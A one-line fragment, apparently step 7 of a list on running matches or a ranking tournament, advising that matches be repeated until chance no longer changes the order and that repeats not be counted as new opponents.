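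7. Repeat the matches until luck can no longer change the order, but don't count repetitions as new opponents.
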